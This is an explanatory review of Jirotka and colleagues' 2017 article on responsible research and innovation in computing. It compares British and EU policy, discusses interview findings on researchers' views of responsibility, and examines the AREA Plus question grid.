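# "Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age" (2017) by Marina Jirotka and colleagues

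## What is responsible research and innovation, and how does the article relate to the EU's version of it?

*Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* is an article on how computing researchers could take responsibility for the effects of their work on society. Marina Jirotka, Barbara Grimpe, Bernd Stahl, Grace Eden and Mark Hartswood published it in May 2017 in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The research came from the University of Oxford and De Montfort University in Leicester. The article argues that computing already has several ways of dealing with ethical questions (codes of conduct, ethics review, an academic field called computer ethics) but no way of joining them up so that funders, companies and citizens can question a project's aims together. To fill this gap, it takes a scheme already adopted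 by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of computing research in Britain, and extends it for computing with the help of 67 interviews. EPSRC also paid for the research.

### What the term means

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an approach to governing research in which outsiders help judge whether its purposes, methods and results fit society's values. In one of the first definitions, René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission, defined RRI as an open, two-way process in which innovators and other people in society respond to one another, meant to make both the innovation process and the products it brings to market ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), an earlier paper by Eden, Jirotka and Stahl from the same project, takes this definition as its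 starting point.

The word "desirable" makes that definition demanding. Ethics reviewers mostly consider whether a particular study may go ahead, for example whether participants have consented and their data are safe. A professional code tells members how to behave at work. A project can satisfy both and still produce something that few people wanted or that harms people who never took part in it. Eden and colleagues used the example of Google Glass, the spectacles with a built-in camera, which privacy campaigners were attacking in 2013, when the product already existed. Under RRI, a wide range of people would have discussed the privacy problem much earlier, while the work could still be changed.

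For this reason, RRI covers a longer period than the older tools. Its proponents distinguish upstream activities (writing funding calls and proposals), midstream ones (the research itself) and downstream ones (turning results into products). Decisions at each stage limit what is possible at the next, so someone has to take responsibility at each stage.

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) uses "responsibility" in an unusual sense. In everyday speech, the word often means being liable for something that went wrong. For *Two tribes or more?* (2022), Randles, Tancoigne and Joly read 27 core documents on RRI and found broad agreement on a different meaning, in which responsibility is forward-looking, more ethical than legal, and shared by a group.

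Jirotka and colleagues want RRI to link the older tools of ethics review, codes and participatory design (designing a system together with its future users) so that they reinforce each other, not to replace them. They also acknowledge the difficulties. Research doesn't follow predictable paths, people in a democracy rarely agree on what is desirable, and people can consult "stakeholders" to serve their own ends.

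That last worry applies to funders too. As Eden and colleagues pointed out, the European Commission's case for RRI was partly commercial, because unforeseen public objections might block the development or sale of a new technology. If RRI is meant to help products reach the market, it's hard to see how it could ever lead anyone to conclude that a product shouldn't exist.

### The British line: from a risk register to AREA

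In Britain the idea grew out of public controversies over science. The "mad cow" (BSE) crisis and the disputes over genetically modified crops had damaged confidence in expert risk assessment, and academics and policymakers came to favour involving the public before a technology was finished. Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2020), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, trace the British use of the term to a pilot that EPSRC ran in 2009. In a call for proposals on using nanoscience to capture carbon, EPSRC required applicants to list the wider social, health and environmental risks of their work, estimate how uncertain each one was and name the person who would manage it. This approach was narrow because a risk register covers what could go wrong but not why the research is being done.

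Over the next three years the approach widened, drawing on public dialogues on nanoscience and synthetic biology, an advisory panel at EPSRC and a small group of academics. In 2011 EPSRC's chief executive committed the council to developing a proper framework, and Richard Owen, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe began work on it.

The academics had a hard case to try the framework on almost at once. EPSRC was funding SPICE, a disputed project on climate engineering, which means deliberately intervening in the climate, in this case by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. At EPSRC's invitation, the academics applied their half-finished ideas to the decisions the council had to make about SPICE in 2011. According to Owen and colleagues, this made the framework less abstract and involved EPSRC staff from portfolio managers up to the executive team. Owen and Macnaghten both helped write that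 account, so they are partly describing their own work.

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten published the result in 2013 as *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. Their framework has four dimensions. Anticipation means exploring what an innovation might lead to. Reflexivity means examining one's own purposes and assumptions. Inclusion means deliberating with the public and other stakeholders. Responsiveness means changing course in light of the other three. In autumn 2013 EPSRC adopted the framework as its policy, rewording the dimensions as "anticipate, reflect, engage, act" (AREA). EPSRC last updated its page on the policy in January 2026 and now asks for the following.

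| Dimension (2013) | EPSRC's verb | What EPSRC asks researchers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Anticipate | Describe and analyse possible impacts, intended or not, without trying to predict the future |
| Reflexivity | Reflect | Consider the purposes, motives and possible implications of the research, along with its uncertainties, blind spots and assumptions |
| Inclusion | Engage | Open up these visions and questions to wider debate, in an inclusive way |
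| Responsiveness | Act | Use all of this to influence the direction of the research itself |

The last A, "act", is the easiest to weaken. Jirotka and colleagues describe it as acting to address the issues that come to light, which a team could do by fixing a privacy flaw and carrying on as before. EPSRC's wording is stronger and closer to responsiveness in the original framework, because it requires the direction of the research to be open to change. Without that requirement, a team could anticipate, reflect and consult at length, and then do what it had originally planned.

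AREA is a light-touch policy, though. EPSRC expects all its researchers to anticipate, reflect and engage, and to tell the council about any concerns that come up. It expects universities to support them, but leaves universities and researchers to work out how. It accepts that detailed consideration may be "premature or even unwarranted" in some research, but may insist on it in other areas.

The project behind the 2017 article developed alongside this policy. Owen and colleagues mention that in 2011 EPSRC funded a project on ethical issues in ICT (information and communications technology), which later broadened to responsible innovation. The date, funder and subject all match those of Jirotka and her co-authors' project. So they had started on a framework for computing about two years before AREA became policy, and had finished their interviews by the time it did.

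### The European line: one label, then a set of keys

The European Commission was already funding work on relations between science and society when its research department adopted the label "Responsible Research and Innovation" (RRI) for this work in 2011. Randles and colleagues put the funding at €88 million in the 2002–2006 research programme, €330 million in the next, and €462 million in Horizon 2020, which began in 2014. The Commission made RRI a cross-cutting issue in Horizon 2020, which meant that every part of the programme was supposed to take it into account. The Rome Declaration of 2014, issued under Italy's presidency of the Council of the EU, gave the agenda political backing, with the aim of aligning research with society's values, needs and expectations.

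That aim is close to von Schomberg's definition. What the Commission promoted in practice was more specific. In *An unfinished journey?* (2021), Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten describe how the original vision came to be framed around five "keys": gender, open access, science communication, ethics and public engagement. (Lists vary a little. Many have science education in place of science communication, and governance often appears as a sixth key.)

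AREA is a way of thinking that researchers can apply to any project, while the keys are policy areas, most of which existed before RRI did. A team could do well on most of the keys by balancing its membership, publishing in open-access journals, passing ethics review and giving talks in schools, without ever asking what its research was for. The advantage of the keys is that officials can count such things much more easily than they can measure reflexivity.

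### Did EU policy take up the British framework?

Jirotka and colleagues call Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's framework probably the most advanced available. They say that EU policy and research had taken it up, citing the European project RRI Tools as an example, and that EPSRC had also adopted and adapted it.

This gives a slightly misleading picture of both sides. Besides adopting the framework, EPSRC co-funded the work, tried it out on SPICE and then turned it into policy. On the European side, Owen and colleagues treat British responsible innovation and the Commission's RRI as distinct discourses that emerged largely in parallel, and report that the people they interviewed in Britain rarely mentioned the European one. They suggest that the European version's narrow focus on the keys may have caused confusion in Britain.

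The interviews by Owen and colleagues are weak evidence against the article's claim that Britain influenced Brussels. The 11 EPSRC staff and 13 British academics with experience of responsible innovation seldom brought up the EU, which suggests that European ideas had little influence in Britain. But British interviewees can't tell us much about influence in the other direction. Owen and Macnaghten also helped to write the British framework, so they may have wanted to keep it apart from a version they considered too narrow.

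The dates and the policy's content are better evidence of whether the Commission took up the four dimensions. It was using the RRI label in 2011, two years before Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten published. The ideas could have reached it earlier through drafts and conversations, and Owen and colleagues say that the academics on the British project did move between the two discussions. But if the Commission had taken up the four dimensions, we would expect to find them in its policy, which consisted of the keys.

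The article's account still has some support where it concerns EU research. Randles and colleagues collected 79 documents that provide the background to RRI in Europe. Most cite either Owen or one of two 2011 reports for the Commission, one by von Schomberg and the other by the consultant Hilary Sutcliffe. Randles and colleagues also name a handful of authors who published regularly on RRI. Bernd Stahl, a co-author of the 2017 article, is one of the few among them with a long record in EU research projects. Someone in his position must have found it natural to see one discussion where Owen and colleagues saw two. It seems that researchers with EU funding drew on the British framework, while the Commission's own policy mostly developed separately.

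The names are confusing. The 2017 article uses the European term, "RRI", but builds on the British scheme. EPSRC adopted the term "responsible innovation" in 2011, but its current page uses "responsible research and innovation" throughout, with the same four AREA activities.

Jirotka and colleagues did take a piece of advice from the European side. In 2015 Strand and colleagues drew up indicators that Commission officials could use to monitor RRI across disciplines and projects, and added that anyone using them would need to redevelop them for the research at hand. Jirotka and colleagues describe their own approach as similar, and they present AREA Plus, their extension of AREA for computing, as something for researchers to keep challenging and adjusting. They don't take up the keys, and they don't mention gender equality, science education or open access. Von Schomberg's definition was central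 to the project's 2013 paper, but he isn't among the references in the 2017 article.

### What became of the EU agenda

When the article appeared, Horizon 2020 was about halfway through, and RRI was less established there in practice than its official status suggested. For *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values* (2020), Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues examined Commission documents, interviewed grant holders and analysed the stated objectives of funded projects. They found that elements such as ethics, open access and public engagement weren't consistently present. Societal values and ethics were nearly absent from the project objectives, according to *Needed: tougher ethics policies in EU research projects*, a Science|Business news report on the study.

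The EU's commitment to RRI seems to have weakened at each stage after the legislation. In the legislation, RRI applied to all 19 of Horizon 2020's thematic funding schemes, but only a few of them gave it much space in their work programmes. The application forms and the evaluators' scoring criteria largely left it out, so an applicant who ignored RRI would usually have lost nothing.

Part of the trouble was that the Commission introduced RRI everywhere at once, without first testing the whole package in a few calls. Gender equality was an exception. The Commission had about twenty years of practice with it before Horizon 2020, and it appeared in the scientific excellence section of the application form, where it could affect the score. EPSRC, by contrast, had begun with a single call in 2009.

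Horizon Europe, the EU programme for 2021 to 2027, gave RRI less prominence. Randles and colleagues write of its "rapid dilution" there, and contrast its quick rise and fall with corporate social responsibility, which took about five decades to become established in business. The British policy has lasted longer. AREA is still EPSRC's stated approach, and UKRI, which now includes EPSRC, lists AREA among its policies and guidance on its *Responsible innovation* page.

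## What did computing researchers say about their responsibility?

Jirotka and colleagues give their interviews only a few paragraphs in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* and quote none of the interviewees. A 2013 paper by Eden and colleagues, which draws on the same interviews, is the better source for what researchers said. Eden and colleagues emphasize that many researchers resist the idea that the social effects of their work are their business, while Jirotka and colleagues attribute the difficulty mostly to computing itself, which spreads quickly, has unpredictable uses and involves so many people that it's hard to say who is responsible for what.

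### Who took part

The interviews were part of a three-year EPSRC project called Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (FRRIICT), which Jirotka and Stahl led. Horizon, a partner institute at the University of Nottingham, lists the project's aims on its web page *Framework for Responsible Research & Innovation in ICT*. The team wanted to understand the ethical dilemmas computing researchers face, recommend good practice to EPSRC and the researchers, and build an online "observatory" to hold the results.

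The team conducted 67 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on what the interviewee says. The interviewees were 48 academics at British universities (from professors to doctoral students), 11 members of funding bodies, three people from companies, three from professional bodies and two from NGOs. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The team recorded and transcribed the interviews, then looked for recurring themes.

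Eden and colleagues chose breadth over depth because a deeper study would have covered only two to four research areas. They also wanted the interviews to promote RRI, since talking to people in many fields would make more of them aware of it and start them reflecting on their own practice.

The team planned to interview a "representative cross-section" of the field, starting with people who had taken part in the event "The Next Decade". This isn't random sampling, and people who attend an event about their field may well differ from those who don't. Stahl, Jirotka and colleagues give the number of ICT researchers as 45, not 48, in an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing. The difference may be because the 48 includes academics in "related" fields.

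### For the public, but not with it

Researchers and funders agreed that computing research serves the public good. As one funder said of the council's programmes, "these are here for public good". Applicants made this case in the "impact" part of their proposals, where they described who might benefit from the work and how, but nobody asked them to describe long-term risks or harms.

Both groups nevertheless distrusted giving the public a say in what gets funded. One funder thought it "ridiculous" to think that a member of the public could tell whether a piece of research would ever affect their life, "because I barely understand [it] sometimes". But the same funder said there was probably a role for the public in high-level strategy.

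Eden and colleagues contrast this with the experience of a research director who held one-day workshops where researchers brought ideas and users said what they needed. Eden and colleagues think engagement could be broader in funding strategy, peer review and within projects, and that computing's methods for working with users could serve as a model.

The funder's objection is partly justified for peer review, where reviewers have to judge technical merit. But it also applies to the funder. If someone who barely understands a field can help decide what it should work on, then technical knowledge can't be a requirement for taking part in that decision.

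### "We are already responsible"

Many researchers already considered themselves ethical. "I don't think I've come across an unethical scientist", said a doctoral student in artificial intelligence. When pressed on what responsibility involved, researchers mostly named reproducible experiments, laboratory safety, data protection and informed consent, which concern how a project is run rather than what results from it.

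The student added that when something goes wrong, the scientists probably just hadn't thought of it. This is close to the argument for RRI, since good intentions don't prevent consequences that nobody has considered. Eden and colleagues suggest Socio-Technical Integration Research, a method that prompts researchers during their daily work to think about opportunities, considerations, alternatives and outcomes, so that they can change a project while it is under way.

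A professor of cybersecurity worried that if a British project were judged unethical, people elsewhere would carry on with the same work. Eden and colleagues accept that international competition matters, possibly even for national security. They argue that funders may therefore bear as much responsibility as researchers, or more, because funders decide which areas to support. But a national funder faces the same foreign competitors, so shifting responsibility to funders doesn't solve the problem.

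The researchers described many dilemmas. Some worried about helping to build a surveillance society or replacing workers with machines. Others were unsure how much physiological data a game should reveal to its players. Roboticists described a debate over whether patients should be able to switch off the robots that assist them. Several interviewees had decided which kinds of military work they would accept.

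Many of the computing researchers interviewed at first resisted thinking through the troublesome effects of their own work. Towards the end of the interviews, though, some acknowledged that nobody had ever asked them to consider such questions. This is one of the more hopeful findings in the paper, because the questions are easy to ask. The finding doesn't show whether anyone's research changed afterwards.

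### Only obvious risks count

Most of the resistance was about the difficulty of predicting consequences. Researchers felt that a risk should be obvious before it affected whether they pursued a line of work. Those in fundamental research said that consequences become visible only once somebody uses the technology, while those in applied research said that companies and users might use it in ways no one foresaw. A robotics researcher, whose team had built a robot that could throw a ball six metres when earlier versions managed one, said, "How you use that performance is not our part I think".

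Eden and colleagues see a direct conflict here with RRI, which is mainly concerned with technologies whose effects are uncertain and unprecedented. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, which comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book on the social control of technology. People can't reliably predict a technology's social effects early on, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in society that it's difficult to change. Researchers who wait for risks to become obvious will therefore tend to act after the technology has become difficult to change.

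Researchers didn't always consider even fairly obvious effects of their work to be their responsibility. A professor of microelectronics said, "I don't specify how things get made", and left the materials and processes to the manufacturer. A professor of mobile computing expected his field to deal with scarce metals and the habit of throwing devices away. Both knew that making electronics harms the environment, but they disagreed about who was responsible for addressing it, which better forecasting wouldn't settle.

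Some researchers hinted, and others said outright, that describing possible harms in a proposal might lose them the grant. Eden and colleagues consider letting researchers discuss harms openly without writing them into proposals. They note that some advocates of RRI want formal rules, and suggest Constructive Technology Assessment as a compromise. In this approach, a group examines how institutions shape research, so that no individual feels accused.

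Jirotka and colleagues also suggest that researchers dislike speculating about the future because science rests on evidence. This explains less than the fear about grants does. The same researchers were willing to speculate about future benefits when a proposal called for it, but avoided speculation that could cost them money.

### The exemption for fundamental research

The fourth finding is that researchers tended to place their work on a scale from fundamental to applied, and the more fundamental they considered it, the less they thought social effects concerned them. "It's not something I think about", said a researcher in natural language processing, who described nearly all his projects as basic research. Applied researchers thought much more about people's needs and preferences, since a household robot, for example, fails if it frightens its owner.

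The scale from fundamental to applied research doesn't fit computing very well. Most interviewees in computer science departments described their projects as a mixture of the two, and a professor of machine vision said that everything in the field was applied except the underlying mathematics. Eden and colleagues cite earlier research by Jane Calvert, who found that scientists use the distinction to protect their status and autonomy and to keep outsiders from evaluating them.

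People were also inconsistent about uncertain consequences. When asked, researchers and funders agreed that society pays for basic research because it may bring benefits later. If distant and uncertain benefits count in favour of a project, distant and uncertain harms should presumably count against it. A fundamental researcher could reply that the benefits are a reasonable bet across a whole field, while nobody can trace the harms of a particular algorithm in advance. That is a fair argument for asking less of individual projects, but funders would still have to consider the possible harms of the field as a whole.

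Eden and colleagues also object on practical grounds that if only applied researchers think about consequences, they do so after other people have already made the important choices about a technology.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

Eden and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They don't report how many people held each view, writing only "many", "some" and, for the contrast between fundamental and applied researchers, "the majority", so a reader can't tell whether a dozen academics claimed the exemption for fundamental research or nearly all of them. The team also spread 48 academics over as many fields as it could, so most fields must have had too few to compare, say, roboticists with database researchers.

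The interviewers also had a stake in the answers, because they intended to develop a framework and a finding that researchers lacked one would support their plan. A blog post by someone who attended the project's first wider network meeting, *Responsible Innovation in ICT* (2011), traces the project to EPSRC's sense that it needed better ethics guidelines, which the results were to inform. Many interviewees were therefore discussing their responsibility with a team closely linked to a body that might fund them.

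People in that position have good reason to sound conscientious, so their awkward admissions are more convincing than their general assurances of good conduct. They would not impress a funder by saying that they never think about the effects of their work, or that they keep possible harms out of their proposals.

All the interviews took place in Britain between 2011 and 2013. Jirotka and colleagues call the study a baseline, but it gives no counts against which to measure later change. New interviews with computing researchers can show only whether the same arguments still come up.

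A study like this can do a good job of showing which arguments people use and how they fit together. A few frank interviewees are enough to establish that some researchers feared for their grants, but the study can't show how common the fear was or whether those who expressed it behaved differently from the rest. It also can't settle who is right. In *From computer ethics to responsible research and innovation in ICT*, Stahl, Eden and colleagues (2014) argue that this is true of surveys in general, since even if a vast majority of respondents think that sharing software is acceptable, it doesn't follow that it is. Similarly, fundamental researchers might all agree that they're exempt and still be wrong.

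### From attitudes to features of computing

By 2017 the team had condensed all this into a short list of concerns, each of which leads to one of the "four Ps" in its framework. The first is that nobody can predict what people will do with the results of computing research. Jirotka and colleagues link this to "logical malleability", a term from the philosopher James Moor's *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). Moor argues that people can shape a computer to do anything they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them, and can let its internal states stand for anything they like. Unlike a steam engine, which supplies power, a computer has no natural range of uses. Moor's example is vote counting. Once American television networks could use computers to project a winner while people were still voting, as they did in 1984, the question changed from how efficiently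 a computer counts votes to what a fair election is.

The second concern is speed. Developers can write software, release it and see it spread around the world on the same day, with little or no oversight, so a review that takes months would finish far too late.

Another difficulty is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to work out who is responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface, overconfidence in the software and weak follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these might have been harmless without the others, which makes it hard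 to pick out one person who should answer for the harm. This doesn't excuse the people involved, many of whom could have acted differently. Jirotka and colleagues think the problem is worse in open-source projects, which cross organisational boundaries.

The last concern is convergence. As computing merges with other technologies and spreads into everyday objects, it gets harder to tell where one system ends and another begins. Jirotka and colleagues conclude that this also makes the purpose of a piece of research harder to identify. This is the weakest of the four concerns, because a project can have a clear purpose even if its product later becomes part of something larger.

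Jirotka and colleagues say that participants discussed five concerns, but they identify only these four. The same mismatch appears in their own manuscript, so the journal's editors don't seem to have cut one. The fifth may have been the difficulty different disciplines have understanding one another, which the article mentions in its discussion of many hands.

It's also unclear how much of the list came from the participants. In the 2013 paper, malleability, many hands and convergence appear in the review of earlier literature, and speed of release isn't among the findings. Interviewees may have raised these points too, since the paper covered only part of the material. But the team seems to have organised what it heard around ideas it already had. The interviews also can't show that computing is harder to govern than other sciences, because the team didn't set out to interview physicists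 or biologists for comparison.

"Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age" also describes the researchers more favorably. It reports that many of them welcomed improvements such as questions to help them reflect on their results. This is compatible with the initial resistance that Eden and colleagues described, but it gives a different impression. The paper omits the distrust of public involvement and the fear of losing grants. The fear about grants is the more serious omission, because questions can help researchers who have never thought about possible harms, but they do little for those who have thought about them and have a financial reason to keep quiet.

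## What does the article propose, and how does its framework work?

*Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* proposes AREA Plus, a grid of questions that a research team works through and adapts. The framework has no pass mark and no penalty for a poor answer. Jirotka and colleagues' reasons for preferring questions to rules also explain most of the framework's weaknesses.

### From codes of conduct to a set of questions

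The article's first example is artificial intelligence. Jirotka and colleagues mention headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence, without judging those warnings, then turn to what they call more prosaic changes that people were already feeling. Their main case is work, where digital systems increasingly shaped how people got jobs, how their performance was judged and what they earned. They ask whose interests such systems serve and how anyone can make them accountable. The example illustrates how conflicts over a technology often surface only once it has become part of ordinary life. The article hardly mentions AI again.

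Computing already has tools for dealing with such conflicts, but each covers only part of the problem. Professional codes address individual members of the profession. Computer ethicists have analysed the moral problems in depth but, according to Eden and colleagues, have had little influence on public debate or policy. Participatory designers bring future users into a project, but usually after someone else has decided its purpose. Jirotka and colleagues want "macro ethics", the ethics of institutions and whole systems, alongside the "micro ethics" of individual conduct. They look to RRI for this because it developed in fields such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology, where public controversy had already pushed scientists to talk with outsiders.

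Jirotka and colleagues argue that AREA on its own is too general for computing because of features that came up in the interview study, such as the speed of release and the number of people who contribute to a system. They also think a computing version can't be prescriptive. People have competing interests and disagree about what is acceptable, so nobody can set a universal definition of responsible research. They borrow the policy scholar Andy Stirling's distinction between "opening up" and "closing down" discussion among experts, and want AREA Plus to open discussion up. They accept that a design team has to settle many questions to build anything, but say it can do so in ways that leave room for diversity.

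The argument is weakest where it infers from disagreement that the framework should use questions rather than rules. Legislatures make binding rules all the time on matters people disagree about. Jirotka and colleagues' own example of computing handling a problem well is privacy, where long debate led to regulation and legislation as well as new design methods. A better argument for questions is that early in a line of research, nobody knows enough to write a sensible rule. But that argument weakens as a technology matures, and by then one would expect some rules.

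### The sixteen cells

AREA Plus crosses the four activities (anticipate, reflect, engage, act) with the four Ps. "Process" is how a team does its research, "product" is what comes out of it, "purpose" is why anyone is doing it, and "people" are those who take part or feel the effects. Each of the sixteen resulting cells leads to further questions, methods and reading. The Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (ORBIT), an EPSRC-supported service, gives a full version in its *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT*. Jirotka and colleagues give ORBIT's website as the home of their online resource. The table gives one of ORBIT's questions for each cell, many of them reworded.

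| | Process | Product | Purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Is the planned research methodology acceptable? | Will the products be socially desirable? | Why should this research be undertaken? | Have we included the right stakeholders? |
| Reflect | How does the team examine its own way of working? | How can anyone tell what the results will lead to? | Is the research controversial? | Who is affected? |
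| Engage | How can the team involve many different people? | What do those people think of the product? | Do others find the research agenda acceptable? | Who is the research for? |
| Act | How can the team make the project more flexible? | What must the team do to ensure that its products are socially desirable? | How can the team make sure that the future it has in mind is a good one? | Who matters? |

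ORBIT lists methods under many of its questions and explains them in a longer guide, the *Area 4P Framework*. One is stage-gating, a project management method in which a team sets decision points in advance and must stop at each one to decide the project's future. In the stricter form that Eden and colleagues describe, an independent panel assesses the research at each gate and advises the funder on whether the research should change direction. Midstream modulation means placing a social scientist or humanities scholar in the laboratory during the research to raise questions that the technical staff might not. Misuse cases describe how someone could use a product to do harm, for example to spy on people. Privacy engineers already write misuse cases to help them design against such harm, for instance by having a system collect less data.

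The top left cell contains prompts on laboratory safety, ethical approval, informed consent and data management. Researchers gave almost exactly the same list when interviewers pressed them on what responsibility involved. Many of them thought their professional responsibility went no further than this one cell, which is a good reason for the framework to include the other fifteen.

The link between the four Ps and the special features of computing is looser than the article implies. The article pairs logical malleability with product and convergence with purpose, while ORBIT's grid pairs "ubiquity and pervasiveness" with product and malleability with purpose. Either placement of malleability is defensible, since a malleable technology has both unpredictable uses and no built-in purpose. The difference matters little in practice, because ORBIT still puts its prompts on unintended use and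 misuse under product. But it suggests that the four Ps are a convenient checklist and don't follow strictly from the interviews.

ORBIT also notes that applied and fundamental research are hard to separate in computing, a feature the article leaves out of its list. This was one of the main findings in 2013, so it is more likely to be the article's missing fifth concern than the trouble different disciplines have understanding one another. Jirotka and colleagues ignored most of the EU's keys, but ORBIT has added several of them, with prompts on gender balance, open access and science education.

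The "act" row is the least convincing. ORBIT also labels its four activities opportunities, considerations, alternatives and capacities. The first three match the steps of Socio-Technical Integration Research, the method of questioning researchers during their daily work that Eden and colleagues recommended. That method ends with "outcome", but ORBIT has "capacities" instead, and much of the row concerns training and infrastructure, such as university ethics committees that understand computing. The closest the row comes to changing the research itself is a prompt to recalibrate the project's vision, which can mean revising the research question, methods or intended results.

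No prompt in that row raises the possibility of stopping the research. The question "Why should this research be undertaken?" could raise it, but the prompts beneath it include economic growth, social need and scientific curiosity. These are all reasons to go ahead, which EPSRC applicants were already good at giving.

### An example: software that interprets an emergency scene

Eden and colleagues describe a case that could illustrate the grid. Researchers develop software that interprets video of an emergency and recognises the objects in it. An interviewee called this kind of automated reasoning a "scientific curiosity", though society pays for it in the hope of better emergency response. The software could miss or misread part of the scene, and another system might use its output to make decisions, perhaps even about whom to treat first. Eden and colleagues suggest discussing such possibilities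 with outsiders while the research is still fundamental and there is no prototype to show. They don't apply the grid to this case, so the illustration that follows uses invented details.

For "anticipate" and "product", the team writes scenarios, stories about different but equally plausible futures. In one, smoke hides three of fifteen casualties, so the control room sends too few ambulances. In another, the software is so reliable that dispatchers stop watching the video, so nobody notices when it fails. In a third, the police buy the software to monitor demonstrations.

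Under "reflect" and "product", the team turns the police scenario into a misuse case and decides to blur faces before storing any footage. It also looks for blind spots and finds that nearly all its training video shows road accidents in daylight. Under "people" in the same row, the team considers who will take responsibility if things go wrong. It can't answer, because the researchers, the company selling the software, the ambulance service and the dispatcher could each plausibly blame one of the others. The team has found this problem of many hands before anyone has been hurt.

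For "engage" and "product", the team talks to paramedics, dispatchers and people who have survived disasters. The paramedics say that a wrong count presented with confidence is worse than no count, and that they would prefer software that marks the parts of the picture it can't interpret.

For "act" and "process", the team gives up on counting casualties automatically and builds a tool that directs a dispatcher's attention to the unclear parts of the scene. The team also sets a stage gate that bars the software from live emergency calls until an outside panel has seen it tested on smoky and night-time footage.

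The team could find out about its daylight footage by looking at what it already had, so none of this required a forecast. But this is an easy case, partly because the software has an obvious use and the team therefore knows whom to invite. Someone working on object recognition in general would hardly know where to start. Everyone in the story also wants much the same thing. If the paramedics had wanted a fast, rough count and the survivors had wanted a person to look first, the grid would have revealed the disagreement without resolving it.

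### Can anyone anticipate how people will use software?

Many interviewees would have objected to the framework's first step. A professor of human-robot interaction told Eden and colleagues that promising research will have no bad consequences would be dishonest, because other people decide how to use it. "You can never predict", the professor said. The general form of this objection is the Collingridge dilemma. Eden and colleagues call its two halves the information problem (a technology's effects are unclear early in its development) and the power problem (the technology is hard to change later).

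Jirotka and colleagues call the researchers' scepticism appropriate, but reply that anticipating is different from predicting. A team starts from what people know and experience now and explores several possible futures, to notice choices it would otherwise miss. ORBIT likewise explains that anticipation "does not seek to predict", and Nulli, Stahl and colleagues, writing for BCS, accept that RRI can't foresee the future or prevent every side effect. People can prepare for an event without predicting it, as they do with fire drills, so this is a fair answer to the professor, who assumed that anticipation means getting the future right.

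Jirotka and colleagues also argue that computing researchers imagine futures all the time, mostly without reflecting on it. They rely on *Envisioning Ubiquitous Computing* (Reeves, 2012), a study of how the field uses visions of the future. Reeves's main case is a 1991 *Scientific American* article by Mark Weiser of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, who imagined computers disappearing into everyday surroundings. Weiser included a short story about a woman called Sal, whose alarm clock notices her stirring and asks whether she wants coffee. Later researchers drew lists of technical problems from this vision and wrote similar stories.

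Some interviewees also speculated when it suited them. A professor building brain models out of computer chips thought it "fairly easy to predict" that, if the approach was right, the work would lead to a machine that fills a large hall, uses megawatts of power and could never go on a mobile robot.

Reeves is an awkward source to cite in support, however, because much of his paper is about how badly these visions do as forecasts. Enthusiasts for virtual reality in the late 1980s and early 1990s expected it to transform everyday life, and one said it would "shut down television". Reeves writes that such visions, read as forecasts, were "manifestly 'wrong'". The web, which began as a way for scientists at CERN to keep track of people and projects, took the forecasters by surprise. Reeves also points out that people write visions for an audience, often a funder or an employer, and he thinks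 Weiser's article was partly addressed to Xerox's own management. He adds that a popular vision can draw a whole field towards the same few problems.

His remedy is to treat visions more openly as fiction, which helps people think about the present and consider several futures at once. He suggests asking who the intended audience is, what endpoint the story assumes and which alternatives it excludes. An AREA Plus team could usefully ask the same about its own scenarios. *The Future as a Design Problem* (Reeves, Goulden and Dingwall, 2016) also starts from the premise that designers can neither know nor control the conditions in which people will use what they make. All this supports exploring futures over forecasting them, but it doesn't show that computing researchers, who have had plenty of practice at imagining success, are already good at such exploration.

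The distinction between exploring and predicting also has a limit. Software is so malleable that a team can always think of more harmful uses, and it can't design against all of them. It has to decide which ones are likely or serious enough to deserve its time, and judging likelihood means making at least a rough prediction. Engineers and insurers do this constantly, so it is no reason to give up. But the interviewees were right that the difficulty remains, and the grid offers little guidance on choosing between scenarios.

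The power problem is even harder. A team might imagine the right harm but not get evidence of it until ten years later, when everyone depends on the product. For this situation, Collingridge advised people to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct, and to be wary of large systems that need a lot of capital and special infrastructure. Following this advice means losing some economies of scale, but people can do it without knowing what will go wrong. Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on RRI have neglected these suggestions even while citing his dilemma.

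AREA Plus has little about keeping a technology easy to abandon. ORBIT's prompts on flexibility, such as agile project management, concern the research project, which can be flexible and still produce a technology that is very hard to abandon. In the emergency example, changing the code might take an afternoon, but returning to the old way of working would take years if the ambulance service had let its experienced dispatchers go. A prompt such as "How would users manage if they had to stop using this?" would add Collingridge's advice to the grid with almost no extra work.

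### Disagreement, engagement and power

Besides the lack of agreement on values and the misuse of engagement, Jirotka and colleagues concede that RRI has built-in values and that putting it into practice may set off power struggles. They respond that most people in the field know all this, which is true but doesn't help much, and that RRI isn't a new system of top-down control. They also say that AREA Plus is "not a panacea" and won't end conflicts of interest, and that at most it may help people understand their own and others' positions and argue from better information.

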